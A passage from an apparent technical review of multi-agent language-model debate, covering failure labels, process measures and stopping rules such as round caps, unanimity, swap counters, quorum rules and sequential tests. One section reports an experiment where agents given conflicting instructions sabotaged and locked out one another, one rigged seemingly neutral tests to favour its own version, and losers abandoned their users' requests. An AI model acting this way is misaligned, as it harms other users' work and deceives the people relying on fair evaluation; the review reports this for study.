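The last row may undercount agents that cling to their answers, so despite its contrast with the hung juries, it doesn't show that agents rarely do this. An agent that ignores a good counterargument could fit "refusal to revise", "anchor-driven recovery failure" or "failed recovery after disagreement", and the coding instructions allowed only one label for each tag. The prompt that produced the tags also suggested examples, including premature consensus, answer drift and failed recovery, but not refusal to revise. The same effect appears with the sycophancy label, which was given to one debate, while 1,053 debates received a label for agents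 agreeing because others agreed.

On a sample of 200 debates, the automatic labels matched those of human annotators well, with a score of 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed labels. People using the same scheme would therefore sort the debates in much the same way and find few refusals to revise.

The tasks differed too. Ersoz's jurors had to stay true to their characters, while most agents in the classified debates answered alone first and had no side to defend. If they still disagreed after five rounds, a moderator usually chose the answer. The kind of deadlock that hung a jury could therefore end in a right answer, and the debate would not be counted among the 3,211 failures. Lasting disagreement was common, since 36.7% of all debates went to a fifth round.

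To see which labels distinguish failures from successes, Pitre and colleagues also coded 500 multi-round debates that ended correctly. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of these and in 71% of comparable failures. However, the model that coded the failures was told that they had failed, while the model that coded the successes was not told the outcome.

This difference almost disappeared in a further set of 304 debates, which paired a correct and an incorrect debate on the same question without telling the coder which was which. Premature consensus and failed recovery after disagreement each appeared in about 45% of the debates, and almost as often in the correct ones as in the incorrect ones. Much of the earlier gap may therefore come from looking for faults in debates already known to have failed. Like the coder of the paired debates, an overseer has to decide without knowing the outcome.

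Becker and colleagues had groups of three Llama-3.1-70B agents debate for seven rounds, even if they agreed sooner. On MMLU-Pro, the exam questions that Hao and colleagues also used, 87% of the groups ended neither better nor worse than they began, 4% improved and 9% got worse. Eight human experts then read excerpts from 170 debates in which the answer had got worse, drawn from all ten tasks. They found a lack of progress in 60 of them, a category that covers repetition, circular discussion and unproductive disagreement.

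A stalled discussion can make an answer worse only if the agents change the answer. Becker and colleagues found that agents that had agreed and had nothing left to discuss tended to propose small edits, some of which did harm. This was most common in open-ended writing. In translation, 76% of debates got worse at some point, and only 8.5% of those recovered, compared with 45% on ethics questions. An overseer should therefore be quicker to end a discussion in which the agents have run out of points if they can still edit the text.

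### Disputes that come from conflicting instructions

Evidence may settle a factual disagreement between two agents, but it can't reconcile incompatible instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software project and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Over four hours, agents of every model tested sabotaged one another's work, and some locked the others out of the system.

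The outcome depended on the model. Mythos 5 ended 98% of its 120 trials in a truce, often after the agents recognised that their instructions conflicted. Most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In some trials all but one agent gave up. This can look like agreement in a transcript, although those agents had only stopped contesting the result.

In several Mythos 5 trials, the agents ended the dispute by testing which version ran best. The agent using Rust, a fast language, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. When users' instructions conflict, the overseer should ask the users what they want, because the agents can't find that out by arguing further.

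### Measuring the exchange itself

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), by another group with the same lead author, measures discussions without using the right answer. It computes its measures from each agent's position in every round, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for the reasoning in each message.

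- Engagement is the average size of the agents' changes of position, with each change multiplied by its reasoning score.
- Responsiveness measures how often agents move closer to the average position of the others in the previous round, also weighted by reasoning.
- Influence asymmetry credits an agent whenever another moves towards its previous position. It is 0 if all agents have equal credit and 1 if a single agent has all of it.
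- Balance is (1 − *C*max / *C*total) × (1 − *V* / (*T* − 2)). *C*total is the total fall in disagreement, *C*max is the largest fall in one round, *V* counts how often disagreement turns from falling to rising or back, and *T* is the number of rounds.
- Stability is the share of agents that could not do better by changing only their own final position.

For multiple-choice questions, every switch counts as a change of size 1. A switch is responsive if the new answer has more support among the other agents than the old one had, and an agent is stable if no other answer has more support among its peers. Applied to the four traces about the year 2100, with every message given full marks for reasoning, the formulas produce these values:

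| Trace | Engagement | Responsive switches | Influence asymmetry | Balance | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late persuasion | 0.22 | 1 of 2 | 0.42 | 0 | 1 |
| Frozen answers | 0 | None | Undefined | 1 | 0.67 |
| Swapped answers | 1 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quick agreement | 0.11 | 1 of 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |

The debate where late persuasion leads to the right answer scores about the same as the one where agents quickly agree on a wrong answer. The first agent to adopt the correct answer gets no credit for responsiveness because its two peers were evenly split, but the dissenter who gives in to the majority gets full credit. Both stalled debates get a perfect balance score because disagreement never falls. The swapping pair gets the best possible score on every measure except stability.

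In real debates the reasoning scores would separate some of these cases. Pitre and colleagues tested the measures by telling agents to misbehave. Dogmatic agents lowered engagement by 81%, and one dominant agent worsened the influence score by 83%. Agents told to flip back and forth lowered engagement by 58%, even though the formula counts every switch, presumably because the judge model scored their reasoning low. The accuracy of the measures therefore depends on how well the judge model scores reasoning.

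The researchers also asked people which of two debates showed better deliberation, using 60 pairs on city planning and 60 on politics. The table gives the range, across models, of how often each measure picked the debate that most annotators preferred. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | City planning | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 50–55% | 49–52% |
| Whether agents reached consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% |
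| Overall score from a judge model | 58–63% | 56–60% |
| Stability | 59–64% | 60–64% |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 63–67% |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% |
| Low influence asymmetry | 70–76% | 65–70% |
| Average of the process measures | 72–75% | 70–74% |

The process measures match people's preferences better than consensus or a judge's overall score does. Some of this match is built in, because annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fair influence and coherence. With 60 pairs, a score of 73% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

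On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, the average of the process measures correlated at 0.52 to 0.57 with whether the final answer was right, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the initial majority was wrong, high-scoring debates reached the right answer 74% of the time and low-scoring ones 40%. But a group can't recover from a wrong majority unless some agents switch, and switching raises engagement by definition. Accuracy also levelled off or fell at the highest values of several measures. All these scores describe finished debates, so the results don't show whether an overseer could use the scores midway to decide when to stop.

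### Which signs have evidence behind them

Repetition is easy to notice but is a weak sign that a run will fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures from UC Berkeley, to agents carrying out investigations. Repeating a finished step was the most common failure in every model, yet with Gemini-3-Flash it appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Failing to recognize that a task was complete was also about twice as common as stopping too early. These agents use tools, and repeating a search may help more than repeating an argument, so the result on repetition may not fully apply to debates.

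The length of a debate can be a reason to check its answer. In the debates that Pitre, Hou and colleagues collected, groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, while groups that needed more rounds were right 46% of the time. Hard questions probably cause both the long debates and the errors. Debates that went past the first round still produced 61% of all the correct answers, so length alone is not a reason to stop a debate.

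Rising confidence isn't a sign of progress. Agents' stated confidence rose by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended on a wrong answer and 5.5 points in debates that ended on a right one. By the last round, it averaged 89% in the debates that ended wrong and 93% in those that ended right.

Missing answers are more informative. On medical questions, an agent that gave no answer in one round gave none in the next 89% of the time. Pitre, Hou and colleagues trained a model on the pattern of answers and confidence, without the text, to warn of trouble one round ahead. It correctly predicted whether the group would recover from a missing answer in 89% of debates, compared with 69% for never giving a warning. It correctly predicted whether the group would resolve a disagreement in only 58%, compared with 55% for never giving a warning.

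Models that read the text don't yet do this reliably either. Becker and colleagues had a model compare successive answers on MMLU-Pro and flag those that had got worse. It caught 57% of the answers that had got worse, but only 15% of the answers it flagged were correctly flagged, because answers rarely got worse.

A dispute about a fact that no agent has looked up is a plausible sign that more discussion won't help. Some indirect evidence supports this. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step factual questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

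The evidence that parallel monologues and recited evidence signal deadlock is weaker. Both describe Ersoz's hung juries reasonably well, but only one of the 18 trials reached a verdict, so there was almost nothing to compare them with. Identical wording also doesn't prove that one agent copied another. When Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at once on a programming project, 18 of them chose the same name for their first branch of code.

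Researchers could test such signs by changing part of a debate and rerunning the rest. *Introspecter*, a tool for analysing failed debates, is built to do this. For example, they could replay a hung jury from its first vote and require every juror to answer the previous speaker's argument. If jurors changed their votes more often in these replays than in replays without the requirement, the monologues would be part of the cause of the deadlock.

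## Stopping rules that watch the agents' answers

Most automatic stopping rules use only the agents' answers, because a program can compare those after every round without reading the arguments. Simple rules count rounds or check for agreement, and more complex ones check whether the answers have stopped changing. The complex rules can save many tokens, but there is little evidence that they lead to better final answers than a fixed limit of a few rounds.

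### Round caps

With a round cap, the overseer tracks only the number of rounds and, at the limit, ends the debate and takes a vote. In the late-persuasion trace about the year 2100, a cap of one round returns the wrong answer, 4, and a cap of two returns 3. In the frozen trace, no cap helps, and every exchange wastes tokens.

Developers can run a pilot to choose a cap on the number of rounds. *When Order Matters* used four rounds in its main experiments, based on the pilot described earlier. That cap suits the average question but cuts off any debate in which the correction would come later.

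Even so, a low fixed limit on exchanges is hard to improve on. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) studied debates in which each agent reads only some of the others, chosen at random. It compared running every round, stopping after two exchanges, and two rules that end the debate based on the agents' answers. Stopping after two exchanges gave the highest average accuracy and used the fewest tokens. The answer-based rules did better on some tasks but used more tokens. Accuracy after one, three or four exchanges was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy after two.

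### Unanimity and looser forms of agreement

Under a unanimity rule, the overseer stops the debate as soon as all agents give the same answer. If they never agree, the overseer usually stops at a round cap and takes a majority vote. *From Debate to Decision* tested the unanimity rule and found that it settled 88% to 98% of questions, on average at round 1.4 to 1.8, counting the first round as 1. The rule accepts any unanimous answer, so it fails on the quick-agreement trace. The paper's alternative waits until a calibrated set of candidate answers has shrunk to one. It settled fewer questions but was right more often on those it settled.

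Agreement may be better evidence when the agents start out opposed. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Llama-3.3-70B judged whether a passage supported the answer to a search query. One copy started from the position that the passage was relevant, and the other started from the opposite position. If they still disagreed after two rounds, a person decided.

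On 700 passages, the two copies agreed 96.5% of the time. Their balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on relevant and irrelevant passages, was 95.2%. A single copy scored 73.9%, but it had to answer without giving an explanation, so some of the gap may come from reasoning rather than debate. Assigning positions doesn't remove errors that both copies make. With two copies of Qwen2.5-72B, balanced accuracy was 89.0%.

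Bilgin and colleagues compared unanimity with two looser rules on the same debates, with a cap of five rounds. Early majority stops when more than half the agents share an answer. Stance entropy stops when the answers are concentrated enough, as measured by

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of agents giving answer *i*. The debate ends when *H* falls below *H*max × (1 − e^(−0.14*n*)), where *n* is the number of agents and *H*max is the entropy when every option is equally common.

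This rule becomes more lenient as the list of options grows, even if the agents never consider the extra options. With three agents and four options, the threshold is 0.69. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until the agents are unanimous. With ten options, the threshold rises to 1.14 and the same split ends the debate. Seven agents choosing among ten options can stop with three votes for one answer, two for another and one each for two more, although no answer has a majority.

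The table shows results for seven agents, drawn from three small models, on MMLU-Pro's ten-option questions.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Stance entropy | 51.0% | 1,924 |
| Early majority | 50.6% | 2,919 |
| Unanimity | 50.8% | 6,256 |

The unanimity rule used more than three times as many tokens as the stance entropy rule for the same accuracy. With GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, scores under the three rules differed by at most 0.6 points on each of four tests. On questions about contracts, the overseer would have done better not to start a debate, because a single GPT-5-mini agent scored 83.4%, while groups scored at most 80.6% under any of these rules.

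### Counting swapped and unchanged answers

Agreement rules keep a stalled group talking until it reaches the cap. *HCP-MAD* tries to end such debates sooner. Two agents built on different models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, first answer independently and stop if they agree. Otherwise they debate, and a program updates two counters after each round:

- The swap counter rises by 1 if each agent has adopted the other's previous answer, and otherwise returns to 0.
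- The no-change counter rises by 1 if both agents have kept their previous answers, and otherwise returns to 0.

The debate ends when the agents agree, when either counter reaches 2, or when the debate reaches the cap. If the agents still disagree, five new agents vote. Two answer from scratch, and three read a summary of the last round. If the two independent voters agree, each of their votes counts as one and a third.

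With the sequence AB, BA, AB, the swap counter reaches 2 after round 2. With AB, AB, AB, the no-change counter also reaches 2 after round 2. Mixed sequences take longer, as in the paper's example from a school arithmetic problem about the age of a phone, where the right answer is 8.

| Round | Answers | Swap counter | No-change counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8, 12 | 1 | 0 |
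| 2 | 8, 12 | 0 | 1 |

The researchers present this as a repeated swap that ended the debate after round 2. By their own formulas, neither counter had reached 2, so the debate should have continued. In another example, the pair moves from BD to DB, then AD, then CB. Every change of pattern resets the counters, so the debate continues until it reaches the cap. The new voters chose the right answer in both cases.

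The next table gives average results over six tests of knowledge and mathematics.

| Method | Models | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on three independent answers | Qwen | 78.1% | 1,376 |
| Fixed debate | Llama | 77.7% | 7,413 |
| Fixed debate | Qwen | 79.0% | 6,111 |
| HCP-MAD | Llama and Qwen | 82.5% | 2,137 |

HCP-MAD used about a third as many tokens as fixed debate and was more accurate, but it mixed different models, while the fixed debates used copies of a single model. When HCP-MAD also used copies of one model, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. Fixed debate scored 78.0% on that test with Llama and 83.9% with Qwen. Much of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from mixing models.

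Most of the savings come from the agents agreeing at round 0. On MMLU, 80% of questions ended there, and 92.2% of those answers were right. The wrong answers among them accounted for nearly half of the system's errors. Making the agents discuss every question they had agreed on doubled the token use and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.4%.

The counters can save at most one round per debate, because the published settings allow rounds 0 to 3 and neither counter can reach 2 before round 2. Removing "adaptive stopping" raised token use on MMLU from 1,977 to 2,753 per question, but only 5.6% of MMLU questions ended without agreement. To explain the whole increase, the counters would have to save about 14,000 tokens on each of those questions, roughly twice what such a question used in total. Removing adaptive stopping probably also kept debates going after the agents agreed.

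HCP-MAD also did no better when allowed more rounds. On 198 graduate-level science questions, it scored 55.1% with a limit of two rounds, 54.0% with four and 50.0% with six. The limit includes round 0, so the two-round version has only one exchange and its counters can never reach 2. The differences are at most ten questions and could be chance, but they give no reason to prefer a longer debate with counters to a single exchange followed by a vote.

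### What the counters miss

Neither counter uses the agents' arguments, because the program extracts only the answer from each message. Suppose one agent answers 4 to the question about 2100, another answers 3, and both repeat their answers in rounds 1 and 2. The agent answering 3 states the century rule for the first time in its round 2 message. The other agent would read it in round 3, but the debate ends before then because the no-change counter has reached 2. The program treats a new proof the same as a bare repetition. Ideal reasoners can learn something even from a bare repetition.

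The final vote limits the damage because three of the five new agents read a summary of round 2. That summary should include the century rule, and the agents may recognise that the rule is correct. If the agent had stated the rule only in round 1, the summary might leave it out.

The agents' instructions also make unchanged answers more likely. An agent may change its answer only if it finds a specific error in its own reasoning, and must keep the answer if unsure. After two stable rounds, the agents are also told that stability suggests high confidence and that they should be extra cautious about changing. Hussain and Nielbo found that such prompts can reduce corrections as well as harmful changes. A pair whose answers stop changing under these instructions might still make progress under others.

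### Waiting for a majority to hold

Aegean, a system by Ruan and colleagues, is designed to avoid accepting a majority that is about to change. It accepts an answer only after at least α agents (the quorum) have given it in each of β consecutive rounds (the stability horizon). With three agents, α and β are both 2 by default, and the cap is five rounds.

In the example where the right answer is 13, the rule works as follows:

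1. The agents answer 17, 17 and 13. The answer 17 has a quorum, so its count is 1.
2. After an exchange they answer 13, 17 and 13. Now 13 has the quorum, and the count starts again at 1.
3. In the next round 13 keeps its quorum. The count reaches 2, and the system returns 13.

With β = 1, the system would have returned 17 at the first step. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, increasing β from 1 to 2 raised accuracy from 85% to about 98%. Increasing it to 4 did not improve accuracy further, and the average time rose to 9.7 seconds, about twice the time at β = 1.

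When five open models worked on olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree. Requiring all five increased the average time from 1,346 to 1,695 seconds.

Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with fixed debate, which waits for every agent in each round and has a fixed limit on rounds. Each pair of figures in the table lists fixed debate first and Aegean second. The times come from three commercial models, and the rounds to convergence come from a separate experiment.

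| Test | Average rounds to convergence | Seconds per question | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 49.2 → 8.0 | 5,700 → 1,300 | 98% → 97% |
| MMLU | 2.3 | 57.2 → 13.8 | 10,700 → 3,300 | Within 2.5 points |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 4.1 | 72.5 → 26.4 | 59,900 → 46,000 | 60% → 60% |
| Olympiad problems | – | 543.6 → 198.8 | 73,800 → 64,800 | 49.5% → 47% |

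Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast, with little loss of accuracy. The token savings were large on easy questions and small on hard ones, where groups take longer to settle.

Part of the speed comes from the system's ability to move on once enough agents have answered and cancel the rest. This is risky if the slow agent is right. If the two agents answering 17 finish first, the system can start the next round without the third agent's answer, and neither of them will see the argument for 13. An overseer who wants to protect a correct minority should at least let every agent finish round 0.

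The rule fails when a wrong majority holds for two rounds, so the frozen trace (4, 4, 3) ends with the answer 4. The outcome of the late-persuasion trace depends on when counting begins. If round 0 counts, the system accepts 4 after round 1. If counting begins after the first exchange, as the published algorithm specifies, the majority changes in round 2 and the system correctly returns 3 after round 3. If the dissenter took one more round to persuade someone, the system would return the wrong answer in either case.

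### The assumption that exchange never lowers quality

Ruan and colleagues prove that Aegean's later answers are never worse than its earlier ones. The proof assumes that after reading a set of answers, an agent always produces one at least as good as the best of them. If this were true, a single right answer would correct the whole group after one exchange, and no agent would switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

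The paper's example violates this assumption. After reading the answers 17, 17 and 13, all three agents should answer 13 in the next round, but one still answers 17.

Ruan and colleagues tested the assumption by having a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, exchange answers with a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4% and DeepSeek's from 70% to 72%. The researchers take this as support for the assumption, since the weak model learned and the strong one was not misled. But DeepSeek was right 70% of the time before the exchange, so in at least 15.6% of cases Llama read a right answer and still gave a wrong one.

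In the experiments described earlier, agents often changed right answers to wrong ones, and these changes can outnumber corrections. In the fixed debates that *HCP-MAD* used as a baseline on MMLU, 14.9% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. These shares imply a final accuracy of 72.9%, which is lower than the paper's scores for fixed debate on MMLU, so the shares may describe individual agents' answers rather than votes. They still contradict the assumption, because it is about individual agents.

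Without the assumption, the proof no longer guarantees that waiting improves the answer. The rule still filters out majorities that change quickly, which is probably why β = 2 did much better than β = 1. But a wrong answer can keep its quorum if the agents have persuaded one another that it is right.

### Detecting when a batch of debates has settled

The most elaborate of these rules comes from Hu and colleagues, who used debates between seven copies of a model to judge answers and statements. A single debate ends when all seven agree or after ten rounds. A separate detector identifies when further rounds no longer change the results.

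After each round, the detector takes the number of agents that are correct on each question, from 0 to 7. It describes these counts with a Beta-Binomial mixture. In a Beta-Binomial model, each question has its own chance *ψ* that an agent judges it correctly, and a Beta distribution describes how *ψ* varies between questions. Given *ψ*, the number of correct agents follows the binomial distribution, as if each agent tossed a coin that lands on "correct" with probability *ψ*. A mixture of two such models can describe a test on which agents find some questions easy and others misleading:

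count ~ *w* × BetaBinomial(7, *a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *w*) × BetaBinomial(7, *a*₂, *b*₂).

The detector then works in three steps:

1. It finds the values of *w*, *a*₁, *b*₁, *a*₂ and *b*₂ that best fit the counts.
2. From these it calculates *F*(*ψ*), the estimated share of questions on which an agent's chance of being correct is at most *ψ*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, at any *ψ*, between this round's curve and the last round's.
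3. It stops when the distance has stayed below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds.

For example, if the estimated share of questions on which an agent has at most an even chance of answering correctly falls from 40% to 33%, the distance is at least 0.07. That is above the 0.05 threshold, so the debates continue. The two-round requirement keeps a brief lull from ending the debates too early. With Gemini-2.0-Flash on one set of image questions, the distance fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again, and didn't settle until round 6.

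The detector can't be used on a new question, because counting the correct agents requires knowing the right answer. A single question also gives only one count per round, which is far too little data to estimate five values. Hu and colleagues therefore report one stopping round for each combination of model and test.

Even with an answer key, a batch may look settled while the agents are still changing their answers to individual questions. Suppose all seven agents are right on 60 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 40. In the next round, all seven switch from right to wrong on ten questions and from wrong to right on ten others. The distribution of counts is unchanged, so the distance is zero, although the verdict has changed on 20 questions.

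### Stable results that were worse than a vote

Hu and colleagues report results for 22 combinations of model and test. Debate with a limit of ten rounds scored higher than a vote on independent answers in 15 of them, the same in one and lower in six. The table shows two of the gains and four of the losses.

| Test | Model | Vote without debate | Round at which the detector stopped | Accuracy at that round |
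|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (following instructions) | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 81.3% |
| JudgeBench (comparing answers) | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 66.1% | 6 | 67.7% |
| JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8% | 6 | 58.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 62.4% | 5 | 58.0% |
| BIG-Bench (sports) | Qwen-2.5-7B | 76.6% | 7 | 72.0% |
| BIG-Bench (sports) | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8% | 7 | 73.7% |

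The detector worked as intended, since accuracy when it stopped was never more than about one point below accuracy at the ten-round limit. But the distance measures only how much the results change, so improvement and decline count equally. With Llama on the sports questions, the detector let the debate run for seven rounds, until accuracy settled about eight points below that of the round 0 vote. An overseer with the answer key could have seen the drop by comparing the two accuracies.

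Hu and colleagues also compared the detector with a fixed three rounds, using Gemini on all six tests. The detector stopped after four to eight rounds and gained between 0.03 and 0.6 points. They describe this as comparable or better accuracy with fewer rounds on average, but the detector used more than three rounds on every test. On JudgeBench, lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.05 moved the stopping point from round 4 to round 6, and at 0.01 the debates did not stop within ten rounds.

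An overseer could still use the detector to choose a cap for future questions by running it on similar ones with known answers. A table of the vote's accuracy after each round, starting with round 0, would be a simpler way to do this and would also show when the best cap is zero.

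## Stopping rules that rely on a judge or moderator

Some systems make a language model the judge of the debate and let it decide after each round whether to continue. Unlike a program that only compares answers, a language model can detect when an agent gives a new reason for an old answer. How well this approach works depends on what the judge reads and what the designers ask it to look for.

### A judge that looks for a satisfactory answer

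*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system in which a judge can end the debate. One debater proposes an answer, and the other has instructions to disagree with it. After each round, the judge reads the debate so far and ends it if it finds what it assesses to be the correct solution. If the judge hasn't found one after three rounds, it picks an answer from the transcript.

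In one example, the debaters disagreed about how to translate a Chinese sentence that literally means "eat up an enemy division". One defended the literal translation, and the other proposed "eliminate" because the verb has that sense in military writing. The judge had no preference after the first round. In the next round both debaters mostly repeated themselves, and the judge correctly chose "eliminate". The extra round helped even though neither debater changed its answer, but it isn't clear from the transcript what the judge learned from it.

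On 200 arithmetic questions that invite a wrong first guess, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a majority vote over several attempts, and 37.0% with this kind of debate.

Liang and colleagues tested the judge's timing by making it answer after a fixed number of rounds instead of choosing when to stop. Translations scored best when the judge chose. Among the fixed lengths, one round scored best, and forcing the debate to continue made the translations worse. These results rely on an automatic score that, according to the researchers, barely reflects the small differences in wording being tested.

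They also varied how strongly the instructions called for disagreement. Some disagreement helped, but debaters told to disagree on every point did so 98.8% of the time and did not produce the best translations. The researchers suspect that such debates become contests. Smit, Duckworth and colleagues (2023) later found in *Should we be going MAD?* that telling debaters to agree 90% of the time improved accuracy on medical exam questions by about 15%. In *M3MAD-Bench*'s tests of the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the adversarial design often did worse than a single agent. The best level of disagreement therefore varies, and an overseer learns little from seeing a lot of disagreement because the instructions largely determine how much there is.

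The judge may also favour one side. When GPT-4 judged debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, it chose GPT-4's answer in 136 of 200 debates where GPT-4 spoke second and 120 of 200 where GPT-4 spoke first. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the judge's own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger debater, and they report no mixed debates with GPT-3.5 as judge, so the judge may have been choosing better answers.

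### Scoring the arguments twice

Bilgin and colleagues gave the judge a more specific task. If the agents disagree after the first round, the judge, GPT-5-mini, scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, such as factual grounding and the handling of counterarguments. Each answer receives the average score of the agents that support it. The agents then revise their arguments, and the judge scores them again. If the same answer leads both times, it wins; otherwise, the majority rule applies.

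A dissenter can win under this rule without persuading anyone. Suppose two agents answer 4 with arguments that score 24 and 26 out of 40, and a third answers 3 with an argument that scores 33. The arguments for 4 average 25, so 3 leads.

With three copies of the small model Phi-4-mini, the judge raised accuracy on MMLU to 67.2%, while the other rules reached at most 62.0%. On questions about contracts, accuracy with the judge was 64.8%, the same as for a single Phi-4-mini agent. GPT-5-mini, the model used as the judge, answers 83.4% of those contract questions correctly on its own, so an overseer would have done better to ask it directly. In the debates it only rated arguments, and it was never given the questions on which the agents agreed at the start.

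The researchers hypothesise that the same answer leading twice indicates sound reasoning, but the judge may only have applied the same preference twice. The rule allows at most two rounds, which limits how long a deadlock can last even if it goes undetected.

### A sequential test of agreement

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses the judge's output as a measurement. The method adapts the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to choose between two hypotheses as data arrive. Here the hypotheses are that the agents have converged and that they haven't.

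1. After each round, the judge gives a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' latest positions agree.
2. The program compares how probable this score is in debates that have converged, *f*₁(*s*), with how probable it is in debates that haven't, *f*₀(*s*). It adds the log-likelihood ratio, ln[*f*₁(*s*) / *f*₀(*s*)], to a running total.
3. If the total reaches ln[(1 − *β*) / *α*], the debate ends with consensus. If it falls to ln[*β* / (1 − *α*)], the debate ends without consensus. Otherwise the agents continue, up to a cap of eight rounds.

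The user chooses *α*, the acceptable chance of declaring consensus when there is none, and *β*, the acceptable chance of missing a real one. If both are 5%, the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. At either boundary, the scores so far are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

In Morandi's worked example, scores follow a Beta(3.5, 6) distribution without convergence, with a mean of 0.37, and a Beta(6, 3) distribution with convergence, with a mean of 0.67. Each score then adds

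2.5 ln *s* − 3 ln(1 − *s*) − 0.58.

The table shows what happens if the judge gives the same score in every round.

| Score in every round | Added per round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | +4.71 | Consensus after one round |
| 0.65 | +1.50 | Consensus after two rounds |
| 0.50 | −0.23 | Runs to the cap |
| 0.40 | −1.34 | No consensus after three rounds |
| 0.20 | −3.93 | No consensus after one round |

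The row for 0.65 also shows why dependence between rounds weakens the guarantee. The error rates hold only if the scores are independent of one another given whether the agents have converged. In a debate, the agents read one another's earlier messages, and a judge that reads nearly the same positions twice will probably give nearly the same score twice. The second 0.65 then adds little new evidence, but the test counts it in full.

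Morandi simulated this by making each score correlate with the previous one. With no correlation, the two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, well below the 5% limit. They rose to 4.4% and 4.8% at a correlation of 0.41 and to 6.5% and 7.2% at 0.6. Morandi considers correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 plausible for real debates but did not measure them.

### What the test did with real models

Morandi then ran the test on debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with another copy of Claude Opus 4.6 as judge. Each benchmark had 200 questions.

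| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote without debate | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
| GSM8K | Fixed debate | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.1 |
| MMLU | Vote without debate | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
| MMLU | Fixed debate | 93.8% | 5 | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 32 |

These figures count the independent first answers as a round. Four calls cover three first answers and one score, so on 98% of the arithmetic questions the test stopped before any agent had read another's answer. That takes far less compute than five rounds, but a plain vote takes even less. Chance could explain all the accuracy differences within each benchmark.

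On MMLU, 99.5% of the questions ran to the eight-round cap. To fit the score distributions, Morandi had used 40 separate questions per benchmark and sorted the debates by whether they ended with the right answer. The test therefore looked for scores typical of debates that end correctly, rather than for agreement itself. On GSM8K, the average score was 0.85 for debates that ended correctly and 0.38 for those that did not. On MMLU, the averages were 0.93 and 0.95, respectively. The agents nearly always agreed on one of the four options, right or wrong, so the judge's score could not distinguish correct debates from incorrect ones. With the fitted MMLU distributions, scores between 0.95 and 1 change the total by at most about 0.3 a round, too little to reach a boundary in eight rounds.

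This failure shows that the agreement score was useless as a stopping signal on MMLU. Wrong answers scored as high as right ones, so the scores provided no evidence and the sequential test kept running. A simpler rule that stopped whenever the score was high would have ended most MMLU debates immediately, and the overseer would have had no sign that the score was uninformative.

An overseer can find this out before running the full system. The average evidence per round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how easy they are to tell apart from the scores. For debates that converge, the expected number of rounds is at least about 2.65 divided by this divergence. In the worked example the divergence is 1.99, so the minimum is about 1.3 rounds. Simulated debates took 2.3 because the last score usually overshoots the boundary. On MMLU the divergence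 was close to zero, so the overseer should use a vote or find a better judge.

Calibration requires debates on similar questions with known answers, and enough of those debates must end in a wrong answer. Morandi recommends 50 to 100 debates per subject. At the error rates in the table, however, 40 questions would produce two or three wrong debates on MMLU and probably no more than one on GSM8K. The GSM8K distribution for wrong debates may therefore be based on a single debate. At a 1% error rate, collecting 20 wrong debates would take about 2,000 questions.

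Even a well-calibrated test doesn't identify deadlock. Reaching the lower boundary in the worked example shows that the agents disagree now, but it is weak evidence that they will still disagree later. Morandi defines non-convergence as the state in which another round is justified, yet the program stops when it detects that state. A dissenter who needs two more rounds to persuade the others would get none if the judge's first score were 0.20. And if a judge scored an unchanging two-to-one split at 0.50 every time, the debate would run to the cap.

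### Training a moderator to stop and answer

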